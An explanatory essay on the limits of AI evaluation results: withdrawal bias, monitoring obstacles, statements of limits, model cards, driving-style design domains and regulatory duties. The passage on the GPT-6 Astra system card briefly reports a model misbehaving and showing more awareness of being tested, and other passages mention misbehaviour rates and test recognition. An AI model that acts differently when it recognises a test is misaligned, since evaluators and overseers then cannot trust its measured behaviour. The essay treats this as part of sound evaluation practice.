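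These protections can bias a test's results, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and withdrawals can remove evidence of failure. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants. If 40 of those 100 and 60 of the other 900 withdraw and have their data deleted, the remaining records contain 60 errors among 900 people, an error rate of 6.7% instead of 10%. A provider could reduce the bias from withdrawals by keeping an anonymous count of outcomes as they happen, if the rules on deletion allow it.

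Requiring decisions to be reversible rules out some field tests. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant while the job is still open, but can't do much once someone else has started work. A time limit also restricts what a test can show, since a six-month test that begins in January includes no autumn applicants.

### Why results expire

A field test covers one version of a system, one group of users, and one period. The provider may later update the model, or the company may add a tool. Users also learn which requests work, and they may stop checking answers that have usually been right. The surroundings can change even if the model and its users don't, as when the company shortened its return period.

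There is no standard length of time for which a test result stays valid. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the sepsis model's performance over several months, while OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more within a typical deployment than from one model to the next. It makes sense to repeat a test after any known change, such as a model update, and to keep checking a random sample for unannounced changes.

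A company that reviews only a small sample of conversations will be slow to detect such changes. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls from 74% to 70%, and the company reviews 200 random conversations a week. It needs about 970 reviews, or five weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If the whole fall comes from account questions, where accuracy drops from 56% to 46%, about 190 reviews of account questions are enough. A company that suspects a particular weakness can therefore detect it sooner by concentrating its reviews there, but it should keep some random reviews in case the problem is elsewhere.

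### Obstacles to monitoring

Many organisations find even this much checking difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It identified five general kinds of obstacle: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility, rapid change, weak incentives and cost. The report collects opinions, so it shows what practitioners worry about but can't show how often monitoring fails.

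Poor visibility may be the hardest problem to fix, because no single organisation sees the whole system. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless the companies that deploy it tell it. Those companies can't inspect the model, and may not know which AI services their employees use on personal accounts. Sharing logs would help, but logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent, and a developer may have promised its business customers to keep their logs private.

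Monitoring methods are a problem partly because useful measures depend on what a system is used for. One participant said that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build common monitoring tools. Others were unsure what to measure, or what to do when a monitor finds something odd. Public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, and participants noted that reports depend heavily on news coverage. An increase in recorded incidents could therefore mean that systems have got worse or that news coverage has increased.

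Questions about how people and systems work together made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected the subject. Security made up a smaller share of the comments than of the literature.

### Checking a claim against later data

To find out whether a claim made before release was right, a company needs to measure the same thing afterwards. Suppose it forecasts that its assistant will solve 60% of problems, based on what pilot customers said at the end of each conversation. After release, to save money, it counts a problem as solved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. Out of 100 customers, 55 have their problems solved, 20 write again and 25 give up. The new measure counts the 25 who gave up as solved, so it gives 80%, which is 20 points above the forecast, although the assistant actually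 fell 5 points short.

The forecast also has to be specific enough for the results to prove it wrong, such as "customers will report 56% to 64% of problems solved in the first three months." Almost any result would fit "the assistant will perform well." The company should record the forecast, and the version of the system it applies to, before anyone looks at the live data. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5.4 forecasts, so readers can tell that some of them were badly wrong.

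Checking what happened after a model was released may require another organisation's records. A developer can read a chat in which its model promises a refund, but only the retailer knows whether the money arrived. The two could agree before release that the retailer will count the successful refunds and share only the totals, so that it doesn't have to hand over customers' conversations.

Sometimes the system's action hides the outcome. If a filter blocks a request as fraudulent, nobody sees what the customer would have done next. The company can have staff investigate a random sample of blocked requests to estimate how many were legitimate. It also needs to investigate a sample of the requests that got through, because customers who commit fraud rarely report it.

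## Writing down where results stop applying

A hospital that comes across an old test report needs to know which version of the system it covers and what kind of patients took part. The people who ran the test probably knew this, and probably also knew of situations in which they wouldn't trust the result. A statement of limits passes that knowledge on. A useful one has six parts:

1. the claim, in terms of something the test measured
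2. the conditions tested, including the inputs, the system's version and set-up, the people involved and the scoring rule
3. the known differences between those conditions and deployment
4. the evidence that each difference matters little
5. the conditions to which the claim doesn't apply
6. the changes that call for a new test

The fourth part takes the most work, and it separates a statement of limits from an ordinary caveat. A caveat like "Performance may vary in other languages" is almost always true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a system in Spanish.

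A small comparison can also be mistaken for evidence that performance carries over. Suppose a system gets 88% of English cases right and 78% of Spanish ones. An evaluator who tries 50 cases in each language has only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so they will probably find none even though the drop is real. The evaluator should report the confidence interval for the difference, which would be about 25 to 30 points wide here, to show how uncertain the comparison is.

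### "Expert level in medicine"

The claim that a model "performs at expert level in medicine" is too broad, because models do much better at some medical tasks than at others. A model could score almost perfectly on medical exams and still make serious errors when summarizing visits or answering patients' questions. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. In another study, doctors judged four public chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients and classed between 5% and 13% as unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

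Here is a bounded version of the claim, for an imaginary assistant that advises people where to seek care. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Bounded version |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3.2 recommended a safe place to seek care (emergency department, GP, pharmacy or home) in 88% of cases, with a 95% interval of 85% to 91%. |
| Conditions tested | 500 written cases about adults, in English, from three British clinics. The assistant gave one reply per case, and two doctors judged it. |
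| Known differences from deployment | Patients describe their own symptoms and may leave some out. Most will use the phone app, which the test didn't use. |
| Evidence on each difference | When 200 patients typed in their own symptoms, 79% of recommendations were safe (73% to 85%). Running the 500 written cases through the app changed the score by 0.4 points (−1.0 to +1.8). |
| Conditions excluded | Children, pregnancy, doses of medicine, photographs and languages other than English. |
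| Changes that call for a new test | A new model, new standing instructions, a new country, or more than 5% of questions coming from an excluded group. |

The evidence suggests that the app makes little difference but that patients' own descriptions make a large one. The developer should therefore give the public the 79% figure, since the 88% applies to cases a doctor has already written up. Even the 79% covers only the recommendation, which some patients won't follow.

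The claim no longer includes "expert level". To restore it, the developer would have to give doctors the same patients and let them ask questions as they normally would. The comparison could come out either way. In a randomised trial of 1,298 participants by Bean, Payne and colleagues, people using language models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources. The two groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what to do next.

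### Model cards

In machine learning, the practice of stating where results stop applying goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model. A model card describes the uses the developers intended and those they consider out of scope, and breaks down test results by relevant groups and conditions. One of the original examples, a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender.

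A model card suits a model with one job. A smile detector has a fairly obvious purpose, and its makers can list the kinds of face and lighting that matter. The makers of a general-purpose language model don't know which products other companies will build on it, so their list of intended uses tends to be long and vague. A card also can't stop someone from running the smile detector on an excluded kind of photograph and getting an answer that looks like any other.

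### Borrowing from automated driving

Engineers of automated vehicles use a stricter form, the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. One car's domain might be mapped city streets, in daylight, without snow, at up to 40 miles an hour. The car can check most of these conditions as it drives. When one stops holding, the car has to respond safely, for instance by handing control to a driver or pulling over.

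Some of this also applies to an assistant. A company can decide which languages, customers, tools and account types its customer-service assistant handles, and ordinary software can enforce most of those decisions. If the assistant's refund tool rejects anything above $100, the limit holds no matter what the customer writes.

A limit on the subject of a conversation is much harder to enforce. A car can measure its speed, but the company needs something like a second model to judge whether a message is about, say, a legal dispute. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 messages fall outside the assistant's scope. If the check catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it lets through 20 out-of-scope messages and blocks 40 legitimate ones. A stricter check would probably let fewer out-of-scope messages through but block more legitimate ones.

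The safe response is also less obvious for an assistant than for a self-driving car. A car can usually pull over safely, but an assistant that declines to discuss chest pain may leave someone without help. It should at least direct the person to emergency care, and evaluators should test that reply as carefully as its replies to questions within scope.

Cars and assistants both face more combinations of conditions than an evaluator can easily test. An assistant with four languages, six tasks, three kinds of customer and five sets of tools has 360 combinations, and testing each with 100 cases takes 36,000 cases. An evaluator could instead start from one standard combination and change one feature at a time. This requires only 15 combinations, but it could miss a fault that appears only when a Spanish-speaking customer uses the refund tool. The statement of limits should therefore list the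 combinations tested, because separate lists of languages and tools would suggest that the evaluator had tested them together.

### Which requirements are binding

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations record how test conditions differ from deployment (MEASURE 2.3). According to Mukundan and colleagues, it also recommends documenting assumptions, consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated (MEASURE 2.5). The last recommendation is the closest NIST comes to an operational design domain, because NIST expects someone to act when use goes beyond those conditions.

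NIST AI 800-2 gives more specific advice about benchmarks. NIST released it as a draft in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The third part covers analysing and reporting results, including qualifying the claims that evaluators base on them. NIST took comments until the end of March and doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Its later drafts cover other kinds of evaluation, and include *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on assessing real-world impact and outcomes, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

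NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers as well, because evaluation results increasingly inform decisions about credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer may see only the headline score and set a premium without knowing about a caveat in a technical appendix.

The EU AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must give deployers instructions that state its intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. The provider must also describe risks from foreseeable misuse, so simply declaring that misuse out of scope is not enough. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout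 the system's life.

These two articles cover much of what belongs in a statement of limits. They don't set a numerical standard for how closely a test must match real use. Also, a general-purpose chatbot is a high-risk system only if someone uses it for a purpose that the Act treats as high-risk.

The EU has a Code of Practice for the most powerful general-purpose models. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a footnote in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the conclusion within the test itself. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and those that do can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under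 the EU AI Act.

US federal agencies also have to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, in conditions that reflect real-world outcomes, and keep monitoring it. These requirements come from a 2025 White House budget office memo, described in *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026). The memo isn't a statute, so a later administration can withdraw it.

### What evaluators actually report

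Most published results lack even the second part of a statement of limits, the conditions tested. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with them:

| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Share of the desired documentation available for a typical benchmark | 10.7% |
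| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Cases with several organisations reporting where scores differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The settings include the temperature, the prompt template and the limit on the length of a reply. Where developers and outsiders had both published results for the same model and test, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and developers had filled in 0.0%.

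The first two figures may make reporting look somewhat worse than it is, because Reuel and colleagues rely largely on software to extract details from existing databases and publications. If a developer gives the temperature on page 90 of a report and the software misses it, the field counts as empty. But a reader comparing two models would probably miss it too.

The 51.9% comes from the small minority of cases that more than one organisation reported, and those may be unusual. The differences also aren't necessarily mistakes. Changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, so two careful evaluators could easily disagree by more than 5 points. Unless evaluators report their settings, a reader can't tell whether such a disagreement comes from an error or a different set-up.

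Reuel and colleagues propose recording exactly what each score refers to. For example, their system restates the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, as a claim about its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, within a collection of tests called Artificial Analysis. This makes the claim much narrower without requiring a new test.

By design, the system doesn't require evaluators to fill in every field. Earlier forms that people had to complete by hand never became widely used, so the system gathers what others have already published. This means it can't supply reasoning that nobody wrote down, such as why a test on textbook problems should predict how well a model helps an engineer.

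The International Network's guide, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, should help with some of these gaps. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, wrote it for outside evaluators. The guide recommends that they define precisely what they are measuring, state what they left out, and match the test to the conditions of use as far as practical. It also recommends that they record which company hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on, and report any sign that the model recognised the test.

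The guide's rule of thumb is to tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items and keep the rest for the final score. This prevents evaluators from tuning on the questions they report, but it also makes the score less precise. A 200-item benchmark would have only 40 to 60 items left for the final score. With 50 items and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about ±11 points.

The guide also excludes tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of its advice and still claim that a well-documented exam score shows "expert level in medicine".

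OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* states one limit of its results well. It compares Astra's misbehaviour on replayed internal tasks with an earlier model's. It discloses that Astra showed more awareness of being tested than the earlier model, and it repeats the comparison on the tasks where neither model showed any such awareness.

That covers the third and fourth parts of a statement of limits for one important difference. But the result comes from work inside OpenAI, so a bank with other tools and tasks would need either evidence that its set-up is similar enough or a new test.

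### Should regulators require boundaries?

Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries. They would put both in a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that affects how an institution treats people. An assessor would then decide how far the institution may rely on the claim. If the evidence supported only a limited use, the institution would get permission for that use alone. If later evidence contradicted the claim, the institution would have to stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

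The main example is an employer that wants to reject job applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model does well on past employees, and managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, because the model predicts only who stays, and people leave jobs for many reasons. The assessor would also make the employer postpone automatic rejection, because the evidence comes from people the employer had already chosen to hire.

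Ho and colleagues put more weight on continuing evaluation. They point out that benchmarks, red teaming, impact assessments and audits can't establish whether deploying a system improved an outcome, because that requires a comparison group. They would add pilots, randomised trials, quality assurance and regular performance measurement.

They also describe a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product with a clause banning any "test or review" of it. The two sides removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. Under such a clause, a customer would have to accept the vendor's statement of the product's limits without testing it.

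The usual objection to stating where results stop applying is that an open-ended assistant has no fixed conditions of use. People ask it about anything from their taxes to their marriages. The developer's tests can't support a claim that the results cover such a wide range of uses, but a narrow claim would exclude most real use and mainly help the developer avoid blame.

Mukundan and colleagues accept much of this. They note that writing down a probability distribution over all possible conversations doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. What people type depends on the model's earlier replies, the interface and their own choices, so a benchmark average doesn't guarantee performance in open-ended use.

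They respond by setting the boundary around a particular use. A hospital that has a model draft messages for clinicians to review has a fairly stable workflow, even though the model can do many other things. The developer would supply evidence of the model's general abilities and known weaknesses, and the hospital would have to show that this evidence applies to its own patients and staff. Where the use is open-ended, tests on chosen scenarios can support narrower claims.

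This works well for the hospital but much less well for a consumer chatbot, because no organisation between the developer and the user limits what the chatbot is used for. The developer can still test the most common and most dangerous uses separately. For the rest, it would be accurate to say that nobody has tested them, rather than imply that the model's exam scores cover them.

A second reply comes from Mukundan and colleagues, who warn that a limitation recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use an output, so institutions should build restrictions into interfaces and staff procedures. In the medical example, the app could ask for the patient's age and direct parents of young children to a nurse, since excluding children in the terms of service would probably change very little.

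One can also spot a boundary that is really a disclaimer by measuring how much actual use falls outside it. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly within its stated scope and 55% outside it, and 40% of the questions it answers are outside. Overall, it answers 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 55% = 76% of questions correctly. If the company advertises 90% while the assistant still answers everything, regulators could reasonably judge the company by the 76% figure. The company could then block out-of-scope questions, improve the assistant's answers to them, or publish the lower figure.

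Continuing evaluation partly avoids the objection, because the evaluator doesn't have to predict every use in advance. But it can become paperwork too. Under a 1993 law, US federal agencies must set performance goals and measure and report their results. According to Ho and colleagues, many agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet.

A recent Social Security Administration plan shows how this can happen with automated systems. The agency aims to cut the time for an initial disability claim to 215 days, partly through automation. Its accuracy goal is based on total overpayments and underpayments, and the plan hardly covers how the agency will measure the automated tools' errors. The agency could therefore meet its speed target while its tools wrongly rejected more people.

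Ho and colleagues conclude that evaluators need independence and enough money, because an agency or company that grades itself tends to choose an easy test. Mukundan and colleagues also want independent assessors where the consequences are severe, and concede that a completed template provides no assurance on its own. Nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases lead to better decisions.

The two proposals depend on each other more than the dispute suggests. Suppose monitoring shows that 15% of the medical assistant's users are asking about children. This is a warning only because the developer stated in advance that the results don't cover children and set a 5% limit on the share of users asking about them. Without monitoring, the developer might not learn for years that parents were asking anyway.
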